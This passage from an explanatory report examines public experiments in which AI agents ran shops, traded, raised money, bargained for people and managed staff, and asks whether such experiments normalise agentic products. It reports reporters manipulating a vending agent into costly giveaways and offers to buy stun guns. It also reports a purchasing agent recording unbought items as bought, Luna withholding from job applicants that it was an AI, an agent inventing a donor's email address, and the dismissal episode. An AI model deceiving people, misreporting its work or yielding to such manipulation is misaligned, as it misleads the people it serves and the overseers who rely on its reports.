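In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the company moved the shop to newer Claude models and gave the agent better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, check suppliers' prices in a web browser and send customers a payment link to collect the money before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared. By then the business had two machines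 in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the whole sale. In one message it set a revenue target of $15,000, put revenue so far at $2,649.20 and got the difference wrong by about $64. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses, which is a reason to doubt products that replace human approval with a second agent's approval.

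Nobody can tell from this trial which change helped most, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months. Its employees were also getting tired of asking for discounts, which made them easier customers.

Some of the remaining failures would have mattered more outside an office. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents liked the idea, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound before another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. An employee stepped in there too. Anthropic had also given the agent no means of payment, so that it always had to check with a human before buying.

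Anthropic wrote in its account of the second phase that having an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal", and called this a subject for further research. This observation and Petersson's remark that the machine had become boring are both about people who saw the shop every day. Employees were trying to trick Claudius less often, so Anthropic lent a machine to the *Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters were new to it.

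The reporters nearly emptied the machine within days. According to the *Journal*'s account, quoted in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*, they talked Claudius into buying the PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" before it gave the console away. Claudius also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes. It lost hundreds of dollars. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* that the team in charge ended the trial after three weeks.

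If the newsroom machine had the same rule about purchases as the office shop, a person had to approve buying the PlayStation. Human approval protects a budget only if the person is willing to refuse, and people who are testing an agent's judgment have a good reason to let a bad purchase through. In a business, approvers could do the same because they are busy, or because the agent has been right the last fifty times.

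Much of the coverage discouraged readers from copying the experiment. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) warned people not to rush to hire an AI bot unless they want to lose a lot of money. Wilkins suggested that the trial might change the mind of anyone who thought AI was ready to transform the economy.

### AI Village's two fundraisers

AI Village's agents had to raise money from other people rather than spend it. For 30 days in 2025, four agents worked about two hours a day and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984, or about $33 for each hour the project ran. According to a summary in the daily log on AI Digest, Sage's website, one agent cited $3,500 as the cost of saving a life through vitamin A supplements. A Claude model wrote the summary, and Sage warns that it may contain mistakes. The agents raised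 a little over half that amount.

In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet as clearly the best fundraiser. It set up the donation page, opened a Twitter account, sent out a press release and answered questions from the public. Other agents spent much of their time writing documents until the organisers urged them to do something else. Viewers could talk to the agents in a shared chat. They sometimes helped, for example by pointing out that an email address an agent had invented for a donor did not exist, and sometimes asked for cat videos or help with maths homework. Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot, and the Claude models refused to tick boxes on websites declaring that they were not robots.

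Sage repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with much more capable models, and they raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had been the main donors the first time. Visitors could no longer join the chat, which removed their help and some of the fun. The agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AI agents, which were unlikely to donate. On one blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

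Her other explanation is that "agents are a thing in the world now", because people use them at work and an AI-run fundraiser has lost some of its novelty. In Tekofsky's interpretation, commercial products made the experiment look ordinary, which is the reverse of the influence critics describe. She warns, though, that a field experiment like this doesn't allow neat comparisons between years.

The donations don't show much trust in agents with money, either. Donors gave to an established charity, so the agent only had to amuse or persuade them enough to visit the donation page.

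### Alpha Arena

The trading agents had far more freedom. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by Nof1, reports that the models traded on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, "with zero human intervention". Nof1 wanted to know whether a model with little guidance and no special preparation could trade systematically from numerical data.

Six models traded for 17 days from 18 October 2025. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* lists the results:

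| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet (Anthropic) | −$3,081 |
| Grok (xAI) | −$4,531 |
| Gemini (Google) | −$5,671 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | −$6,267 |

Together they turned $60,000 into about $43,200. Each of the six made money on only 25 to 30 percent of its trades. A trader that makes money on 30 percent of its trades comes out ahead only if its average gain is more than 2.3 times its average loss, so Qwen must have profited from a few large gains rather than from being right more often. A few large gains over 17 days are hard to tell from luck.

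News outlets drew opposite lessons from the same figures. Protos declared in its headline that language models can't trade crypto, while the Chinese business outlet Jiemian presented the contest as a national victory in *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

Nof1 then moved to US technology stocks. A Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models each traded $10,000 in each of four two-week contests. They lost about a third of the $320,000 total, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Given the same instructions, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, told Bloomberg that language models can't really make money by themselves because they can't properly weigh the many things that move share prices. They also trade too often and at the wrong times.

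The contests use real money partly because the usual way of testing a trading strategy, running it on old prices, doesn't work for a language model. If a model was trained on text from after March 2020, its training data already includes what the markets did that month. Live trading avoids this problem, but Jim Moran, who writes about the contests on the blog Flat Circle, called most of them too short and too noisy for firm conclusions. A contest with enough models will nearly always produce a profitable one that someone can advertise. In all 11 contests Moran tracked, at least one model made money, but the median model was profitable in only two.

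### Agents that bargain and buy for other people

Agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* represented individual people, whereas Claudius sold things on its own account. This is much closer to what an agentic product does. The company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each a $100 budget and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated with one another, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* notes that no human signed off on anything during the run. The goods included a snowboard, a folding bicycle and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

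VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the deals were worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly gave some participants Opus, its stronger model, and others the smaller Haiku. On average, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average deal, but participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were doing worse.

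That finding matters for payment products because they protect customers mainly by letting them set limits and complain afterwards. A customer who told an agent to spend no more than $30 on a used lamp would see nothing wrong with paying $27, even if a better agent would have got it for $24.

Project Deal also comes closest to measuring whether people who try an agent want to buy one. Afterwards, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for a similar service. But they were volunteers from an AI company, and Anthropic joked that they might have an abnormal willingness to let AI into their lives. Nobody knows whether taking part raised or lowered the figure, because participants weren't asked the same question before the trial. VPNCentral reports that Anthropic described the project as a pilot and not a product launch, although the company wrote that it suspects more trade between agents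 is not far off.

In June 2026, Andon Labs ran a smaller trial of an AI purchasing agent at the Fortune conference for chief operating officers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 Fortune journalists asked the agent, called Vendo, to procure supplies for the attendees and then tried to break it. Vendo was harder to fool than the newsroom machine. It refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a request backed by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. It was worse at keeping track of orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. It lost several, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

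### Payment products

Card companies were building payment systems for agents before the public had heard of Claudius. Visa announced Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Agent Pay in late April 2025, and Anthropic first described Project Vend that June.

insights4vc, in *Stablecoins in Agentic Commerce*, an investor newsletter, explains what the two schemes have in common. Both extend network tokens, which are substitute numbers that stand in for a card's real number so that a shop never has to hold it. In the agent version, the token belongs to one particular agent and works only within constraints that the cardholder has set. The card companies want to keep their existing arrangements for risk, fraud and disputes.

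AI companies followed with payment products in September 2025. OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT with the payments company Stripe. The user confirmed each order before paying, and the seller remained responsible for delivery and returns. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules under which a customer signs a digital "mandate" for either a specific basket of goods or, if the agent is to buy later while the customer is away, conditions such as a maximum price. These terms may have changed in the year since, but they show what both companies thought customers and banks would accept at launch.

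The payment products gave agents much less freedom than the experiments did. Andon Labs let its café agent work out the details, and Nof1 let its models bet their whole stake. OpenAI's shoppers, by contrast, had to approve each purchase. A Google-style mandate allows the agent to buy without a final confirmation, but only something the customer has already described. Even if the experiments had made customers comfortable with agents that spend as they see fit, these products were not designed to take advantage of that.

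Keeping the old dispute rules does not resolve cases where an agent buys the wrong thing. Card rules mostly distinguish payments that the cardholder authorised from payments that somebody else made. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for under $100, and it buys the wrong size in a no-returns sale. No thief was involved and the price was under the limit, but the customer never chose those shoes. A spending limit caps the loss but does not settle whether the customer, the shop or the agent's maker should bear it.

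Trading is further behind. ThinkAdvisor reports that JPMorgan and the hedge fund Balyasny use language models for nearly everything except trading real money, where the industry still insists on a human in the loop. In May 2026, Azhang himself said of giving a language model money and letting it act on its own, "that's not a thing yet".

### Sellers and investors who cite the experiments

Agentic products and the experiments may have arrived in the same period because models improved, so timing alone is weak evidence of a link. There are at least three documented links, in which someone who sells or funds a product named an experiment as a reason to want it.

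The most direct example involves Nof1. In 2026 SUI Group, a listed company that invests in the cryptocurrency of the Sui blockchain, announced that it had co-led a $15 million funding round for Nof1 and contributed $3 million. In its press release, SUI Group called Alpha Arena Nof1's flagship experiment, cited over 50 million views on social media and reported that models made a profit in only 6 of 32 results. It argued that the contests "validated" Nof1's central idea that today's models need purpose-built training and infrastructure to trade well. Nof1 plans to supply these, first in a second season and then on a consumer platform. SUI Group hopes to use the models to earn a return on its own treasury.

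So an experiment did help to sell a product, but by showing the models fail. An investor who reads that language models lost a third of their money sees a gap for somebody to fill, not evidence that agents are safe with money. Ploum's complaint that each failure becomes a reason to carry on fits this case better than the claim that viewers come to find agents acceptable. The 50 million views also gave an unknown startup an audience of possible customers, even if many came from the same people or from people laughing at ChatGPT.

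SUI Group's press release attributes the 32 results to both seasons of Alpha Arena, but the four stock contests, with eight models each, already account for all 32. Adding the six crypto results makes 8 profitable results out of 38. The other lead investor, the hedge fund Karatage, owns 5.63 percent of SUI Group, and Karatage's two founders are SUI Group's chairman and chief investment officer. SUI Group says that its independent directors approved the investment, but the two lead investors hardly judged Nof1 separately.

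Andon Labs provides the other two cases. Its recruitment page, *Andon Labs*, on the website of its investor Y Combinator, offers "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", calls the company's vending machine at Anthropic "a huge hit", and mentions that its paper on the simulated vending business got almost a million views. Anthropic concluded after the first phase that it would not hire the agent, so "hit" must refer to attention or to what came later. The page is for job applicants, not customers, and it promises research on controlling AI. But it is a clear example of a company using an experiment to promote itself and presenting the absence of human approval as the attraction.

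The third case is Lukas Petersson's talk at the Fortune conference, where he doubted that humans could do much better than the vending agent. He advised the executives to build a "shadow copy" of their company, let an AI run it alongside the real one and see where it fails. He estimated that AI could already replace the people in a vending business, and that it would be able to do the same at something like Walmart in two years and in health care in five. Lichtenberg reports no sales figures to support the comparison with humans. Six months earlier, Anthropic had written that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

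Petersson was trying to persuade people whose decisions others must follow. But a shadow copy is a test, and a company could run one without letting the agent spend any money. He also admitted that the agents work best in the simplest businesses, and that the agent "gets a bit overwhelmed" when asked to do a hundred things in parallel. Slack's chief operating officer pressed him on how such agents cope with many people and tools at once. An executive could have left with a plan to replace staff or a list of things to check first.

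All three links lead to companies that ran an experiment, or to an investor in one. They show that operators use the experiments for publicity, which hardly anyone disputes. The critics fear a wider effect, that one company's shop makes it easier for another company to sell an agent that makes payments, and the links don't show that.

Nof1's planned consumer platform could provide a better test if the company asked new customers whether they had followed Alpha Arena and how much money they would let an agent trade without approval. If those who had followed the contest set higher limits than those who hadn't, the critics would have some evidence, although keen traders are more likely both to follow it and to take risks.

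### Whether the losses taught anyone to set limits

Public experiments could also make companies more cautious. A company that has read about free PlayStations might give its own agent a smaller budget, or none. Anthropic is the clearest example of an operator publicly drawing such lessons. Forcing Claudius to follow procedures was among its most useful changes, and the company said it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters". It also expects that designing guardrails for such agents without limiting their economic potential will be one of the industry's hardest problems.

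But most of Anthropic's changes were meant to make the shop more profitable. Payment links and better cost records protect the seller. The rule that a human must check purchases was already in place in the first phase, so the losses did not prompt it. Anthropic chose not to add sophisticated new defences against manipulation, which is partly why the *Journal*'s reporters manipulated the agent so successfully.

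In response to its losses, Nof1 plans to let the models search the web, think for longer and take several steps at a time in the second season. That may be sensible if the models lost because they lacked information, but it does not limit how much they can lose.

After complaints about unsolicited emails, Sage did tell its agents to stop sending them, as Willison (2025) reports in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. It made the change because the emails annoyed strangers, not because of a loss of money.

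The card companies' spending constraints can't have come from Project Vend, because the companies announced their schemes before Anthropic had published anything about it. Banks have an even older reason to keep people in charge of trades, which is that they are responsible for the losses. The experiments may still have strengthened the case for caution inside such firms, but confirming that would take a payment product designer saying that a particular failure led them to lower a limit or add a confirmation step.

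The public record may also become less useful as agents improve. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that no trading bot he follows has shown a lasting advantage. He expects that when one does, its owners will keep quiet, because the strategy will be worth more to them than publicity. The public is therefore likely to keep seeing trading agents that lose money long after others have become profitable.

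## Agents managing people, from hiring to dismissal

When an agent manages a shop's staff, its mistakes affect people who need their wages, whereas a trading agent's $3,000 loss falls on the company that put up the money. If the critics are right, friendly coverage should make even this kind of management look harmless, viewers should get used to it, and employers should become more willing to buy software that hires and dismisses people. Two of the experiments put agents in charge of employees, at Andon Market in San Francisco and Andon Café in Stockholm, and the San Francisco shop has already dismissed someone.

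### Hiring and supervision at Andon Market

Besides the $100,000 budget, Andon Labs gave Luna a corporate card, internet access, email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. The agent still needed people for the physical work. According to Blooloop, Luna found painters on Yelp, instructed them over the phone and paid them when they finished. It also found a contractor to build the furniture and put up the shelves.

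Luna advertised for permanent staff on the job site Indeed. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each over Google Meet, with its camera off. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, as a human shopkeeper might have done. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that some applicants got an offer after a single call.

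Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour may not be the real cause, but Luna's implies that many good applicants would rather not have an AI boss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public has grown used to them. An applicant who took a job without knowing that the manager was an AI had not accepted being managed by one, so taking the job is not evidence of normalization.

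Luna also set the wages. Success reports that it paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man. With so few hires, nobody can tell whether the gap came from differences in experience or bias in the model. According to the same article, Luna reviewed camera footage, saw an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour and updated the staff handbook. Few human managers would bother to watch footage of a quiet hour, but an agent can review all of it with little effort. It may therefore supervise people more closely than a human boss, even if it responds mildly to what it sees.

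Luna was much worse at scheduling. The Next Web reports that it lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. Ryan probably describes the same mix-up but dates it to opening day. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article from the technology outlet The Decoder, reports that Luna also approved seven consecutive days of shifts, for which California law may require extra pay. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have to pay it.

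Staff could do little to make up for the agent's failures. Customers normally pay by picking up a wired telephone and telling Luna what they want. When John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital, visited in June, Luna was offline. The employee in the shop was not authorised to take cash, a card or a payment app. The visitors spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

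According to News Anyway, Andon Labs uses an automatic system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when it breaks a rule, and staff can step in over Slack. According to Andon Market's post in Luna's voice, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and turns to "the Board" when it gets stuck. These checks catch an agent that breaks its instructions or asks for help, but they are much less likely to catch one that has forgotten its own rules, which is how the trouble with the late employee began.

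### Who dismissed the late employee

Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before hiring, after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that under the lateness policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness to fewer hours or dismissal.

One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, which some retellings wrongly describe as absences. On one Sunday, working alone, they opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna excused the lateness each time. When the employee wrote that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna told them not to rush because the shop was always quiet at that hour, and they clocked in at 11:08. According to TechFeed, Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. The employee also bought themselves snacks with the company card, ignored instructions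 and left the shop floor without permission.

Andon Labs eventually stepped in. The table draws on the company's own write-up, which Mint and TechFeed relay, and on *TIME*'s reading of the conversation logs, which Mint reports in *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. The detail about how to break the news comes from Pirate Wires.

| What Andon Labs staff did | What Luna did |
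|---|---|
| Told Luna to search its memory for the handbook | Found it and proposed a documented verbal warning |
| Told Luna that formal talks had already taken place, and asked it to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit" | Recommended dismissal, and offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as the alternative |
| Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out | Advised that the news should come in a conversation, which left it to a person |

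People decided on the dismissal, with the agent's help. Luna first proposed a warning, which would have left the employee in the job. It explained that there was "no prior formal step on file" and added that it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting". Staff then supplied a cause. Lukas Petersson, the Andon Labs co-founder, admitted to *TIME* that the question about the right fit was "leading". He also argued that the dismissal was not unethical because a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier, and he is probably right about that. But the company's announcement, which NDTV reproduces, read "an AI boss has fired a human employee", a line that omits Luna's initial proposal of a warning.

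Here the people whose approval was meant to check the agent pushed for the harsher step, and the agent resisted but gave way after a couple of messages. An ordinary manager could use an agent in the same way, asking again with more detail until it recommends what the manager already wanted. The employee would then hear that the system had recommended dismissal, and might see less point in arguing.

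Reports differ on several details. The Next Web and Free Press Journal say Luna issued warnings for months, but Luna's own message about the empty file contradicts them. People at Andon Labs probably held the earlier talks, and Luna had no record of them. The company announced the dismissal on 14 August, but *TIME* placed the firing in the month before. The Next Web names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs, which is better placed to know, named Claude Opus 4.8. The company changes the model from time to time, and News Anyway describes another incident in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. An employee wrote that they would be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue".

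Andon Labs also tested whether other models would have made the same choice. According to TechFeed, it replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. In a separate test, the older GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20 percent of runs. Three runs per model is a very small sample, since a model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three. Even so, the results suggest that whether an employee keeps a job could depend on which model the company is using at the time.

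GPT-4o's result counts against the idea that the models simply agreed with whoever was asking. Critics had faulted that model for flattering its users, so it should have been the quickest to go along with a leading question. Its tendency to please may have extended to the employee.

Luna found a candidate to replace the dismissed employee, and the models recommended hiring this person in all 21 replays, treating a long list of short jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the last employee, they recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the referees. It ran a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring the candidate, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The candidate was turned away only because Andon Labs then insisted on at least one reference.

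In early coverage, Petersson presented this softness as reassuring. He told Business Insider that the experiment had not shown an AI manager to be more ruthless or worse for the employee. But he told *TIME* that models are "increasingly being trained to be more ruthless", and the replays, in which stronger models dismissed more readily, support this. Luna's behaviour reflects a few models from the summer of 2026, so viewers who concluded from it that AI bosses are gentle may not find this true of later models.

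### Working for Luna and Mona

The Stockholm café gave its agent similar powers on a smaller budget. Fortune describes a lead agent that passes purchasing, messages and logistics to sub-agents. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Petersson says there are zero human "decision-makers". The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that both businesses are struggling to make a profit.

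Mona's mistakes made the baristas' work harder. The agent messaged them outside working hours, forgot their leave requests and asked them to pay for supplies themselves. A human manager has to be awake to message staff at midnight, which sets some limit, but an agent can do it at any hour. Asking baristas to buy supplies is worse, because they are then lending money to their employer, and it can be hard to refuse a boss even when the boss is software.

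TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona together approved all 26 leave requests they received and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. But approved leave is not much use to an employee who has already booked a flight if the agent then forgets the approval.

Baristas also had to correct the agent. In a post that Willison quotes, Andon Labs recounts how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas evidently knew better than to try, but a new employee might put the eggs in the oven if the manager said to.

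The KTH economist Emrah Karakaya asked who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. The same question arises if a barista gets hurt while following Mona's instructions. For now, there is an obvious company to hold responsible. The Next Web observes that the question is harder when nobody takes responsibility for the agent, and a company selling such a manager to cafés would probably try to pass responsibility to the café owner.

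Employees who have talked to reporters about Luna agree that it is lenient but disagree about how much this matters. One told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called the manager "a damn near non-entity". A colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Felix Carson, who spoke to *TIME*, also called Luna lenient, but said of working for it, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." Asked about AI managers becoming more common, he said he would at least hope not.

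Luna had hired three people before the dismissal, so two remained, and both remarks could have come from the same person. Somebody can find a job easy and still dislike having software as a boss. Carson's words are better evidence on the critics' third claim, because he sees the agent at work more often than almost anyone and still does not approve of it. Yet he continues to go to work. If enough people take such jobs because they need the money, AI managers could become common without becoming acceptable to the people they manage.

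Easy work also depends on someone covering the losses. *TIME* reports that the shop's balance fell by $38,814 in five months, from $100,000 in March to $61,186, and partly blames lenient management. (The Hustle has the shop "down $62k", apparently mistaking the remaining balance for the loss.) If the rent came out of that account, five months of it, or $37,500, would explain nearly all of the fall. Andon Labs can afford a lenient manager because it is paying for research, but a shop owner with the same figures would want a stricter agent or none at all.

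### How the press presents an AI boss

The critics' second claim, that humour and human names make agents look harmless, has some support in the coverage of Luna. Moneywise repeats what Luna told *USA Today*, that AI "empowers people" by handling mundane work while employees concentrate on "creative decisions". The article then explains that Luna chose the music, designed the logo and organised the mural, while the employees receive packages and stock the shelves, which is almost the reverse of what Luna described. A human spokesperson might have made the same pitch, but readers may not recognise it as a pitch when it comes from a shop's software.

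Some journalists notice the problem with describing AI agents as people. Sherwood News reminds its readers that AI systems are not people even if they have names, then asks them to excuse it for writing about Luna as though it were one. This is difficult to avoid because "Luna hired a painter" is short and clear, while an accurate version would have to mention the agent, its model, the company that set it up and the staff who watch over it.

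News of the dismissal was less cosy. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) referred to the film's killer robot, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* was a pun on Anthropic's name. The Terminator headline is also a joke, but not a reassuring one, and like other headlines about the firing it implies that the agent has a will of its own. The OECD's automated incident monitor is more misleading. The headline of its entry, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), presents the shop's financial losses as a result of the firing, but the lateness and the losses both came first.

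So the presentation may make an AI boss look independent more than kind, and that impression of independence could matter more. Readers who find Luna funny but dim have no particular reason to want an AI boss at work, but if they believe it already hires and fires alone, they may see requiring human approval as a step backward.

### Normalization of deviance

Operators, like audiences, can get used to things. Sociologists call this the normalization of deviance, in which a group widens what it tolerates because earlier departures from its standard did no visible harm. Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas damaging them. Gas did damage them on several earlier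 flights, but the shuttles returned safely. After each flight, engineers and managers examined the damage, judged it acceptable and flew again, until damage that might once have stopped a launch had become expected. Each decision seemed reasonable compared with the one before it, and Vaughan did not think the people involved were knowingly breaking rules.

Andon Labs' progress from a vending machine to a shop to a dismissal superficially resembles this pattern. It would be an example only if each step departed from a standard the company had previously held, and if the company took the next step because the last one had caused no visible harm.

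Andon Labs' move from the vending machine to the shop fits Vaughan's pattern poorly, because the company moved on when the agents improved, and no earlier rule of its own appears to have kept agents out of shops. In its launch announcement, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company wrote that models had become so good that running vending machines was "too easy for them now". But The Next Web points out that even after the improvements to Project Vend, Anthropic still recorded a worrying naivety about contracts, security threats and impostors. Giving agents staff to manage despite these known faults, which had not hurt anyone so far, is closer to Vaughan's pattern.

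Blooloop quotes Andon Labs as saying that workers at its shop "are not at risk" and that no one's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone, "For now". About four months later, the company announced that one of them had lost their job on an agent's recommendation. The second statement was still accurate, because people had prompted the recommendation, reviewed it and carried it out. The broader claim that staff were not at risk was less accurate, although it is hard to blame the experiment for the dismissal of someone who was late for three-quarters of their shifts.

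The word "alone" weakens the promise, because a person who reads the agent's recommendation for a minute and approves it satisfies the wording as well as one who spends a week interviewing everyone. Petersson told Business Insider that this firing was warranted, and that his company would overrule Luna if a decision was illegal or unethical. That standard for overruling is reasonable, but it is looser than asking whether the reviewer would have made the same decision, since many bad dismissals are legal.

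"For now" distinguishes this case from the shuttle. Andon Labs said from the beginning that people would not be able to stay in the loop, whereas NASA's engineers did not announce that they would accept more damage in future. Outsiders therefore have a chance to object before human review ends. But when it does, the announcement will also let the company present the change as something it had predicted, and nobody will be able to call it a broken promise.

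One dismissal cannot show a drift toward treating such dismissals as normal. A fifth or tenth might, if staff had stopped checking the logs or Andon Labs no longer thought a firing worth writing about. For now, the company treats this one as remarkable. It published the logs that made its agent look forgetful, and The Star quotes it calling the dismissal "a single event".

The employee's lateness may be the best example of normalized deviance in this case. The employee did not meet the handbook's standard, and Luna excused each late arrival, partly because the first hour was quiet. This also kept the handbook's rule from applying, since it counted only unexcused lateness. The example is imperfect because Luna had lost track of the handbook and was not reinterpreting it. Andon Labs staff remembered the handbook but let Luna carry on for months before telling it to look at it. A lab that wants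 to see how an agent fails has a good reason to wait, but other employees were working with the unreliable colleague in the meantime.

### Software that already manages people

Companies were using software to assign, monitor, rate and dismiss workers long before Luna wrote a handbook. Researchers call this algorithmic management. In 2019 Colin Lecher reported in The Verge, citing documents from a labour dispute, that Amazon had dismissed about 300 workers at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for low productivity. Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals automatically, although the company said supervisors could override it. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber cut off drivers whose average rating from passengers falls too low. These drivers effectively lose their jobs, and may never have spoken to a manager.

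Large shops are moving in a similar direction without agents. *Target is starting to track employees’ unexcused lateness and absences* (Burleigh, 2026) describes a system under which employees at the American retail chain lose their jobs when they reach 12 points. If every late arrival counted as a full point, the employee at Andon Market would have passed the limit well before the seventeenth, so Luna was more lenient than Target's system would have been.

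Managers were already consulting chatbots about dismissals before Luna. In July 2025, nine months before Andon Market opened, Gilman (2025) wrote about managers who ask AI for help with major personnel decisions. She quotes an adviser who says companies should provide training and clear guidelines or risk unfair decisions and the loss of employees' trust. These managers do privately what Andon Labs did in public, and without published logs, nobody else can see whether their questions were leading.

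This makes the fourth claim, that acceptance of the experiments carries over to commercial products, hard to support for authority over workers. The Next Web describes Skan AI, which raised $63 million to watch how office staff work and build agents that copy them, as the commercial version of the same idea. But the comparison is the journalist's, and nothing shows that either company relied on the other. No employer appears to have cited Andon Market as its reason for letting software hire or dismiss people. Petersson told Business Insider that companies "will be run completely by AI in the future", but even an employer who believed him would need a reason to replace its points system with a lenient, forgetful agent.

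The experiments show an agent with discretion over a whole job, which the existing systems don't have. Amazon's software applied a rate and Target's adds up points, so a worker can learn the rule, keep count, and complain if the count is wrong. Luna wrote the rule, lost track of it, waived it, found it again, and then weighed an employee's whole record, so a worker could not tell from the rule alone whether their job was safe. Another model given the same record might have decided differently.

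Discretion can also help the worker. The Conversation describes how automated systems dismissed a man named Diallo after his previous manager did not renew his contract on a new computer system. His managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule the system. The article argues that the software lacked the intelligence to recognise that something had gone wrong. An agent like Luna would probably have taken an explanation into account. But the discretion that lets Luna accept an employee's excuse at 10:45 also lets it accept a leading question from the company, which can ask more often.

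Workers' influence over such a manager depends on their position. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia. It caught about 70 percent of the edits identified as vandalism and sometimes overruled human editors. The researchers read weeks of public debate from the bot's approval process and found that contributors pushed back until its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions.

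Here, people became familiar with a program that judges their work and demanded more safeguards as a result. But Wikipedia needs its volunteer editors, and they argued before the bot got its powers, whereas Luna wrote its handbook before it had any employees who could object.

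## How regulators and lawmakers have responded

The critics' fifth claim is that people who grow used to agents ask for fewer safeguards. Governments publish and date their rules, so researchers can compare what officials did before and after the experiments became known, and can often find out why.

If officials grow used to AI agents, they might cite Project Vend or Andon Market as a sign that agents can safely run a business. Lawmakers might exempt agents from a rule that human managers must follow, or drop a requirement for human approval. An inspector might visit a café with an AI manager and check only the coffee machine. Governments often weaken or postpone rules because employers lobby them or because they fear losing businesses to another state, so a weaker rule supports the critics only if the experiments helped to weaken it.

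### The café's inspection

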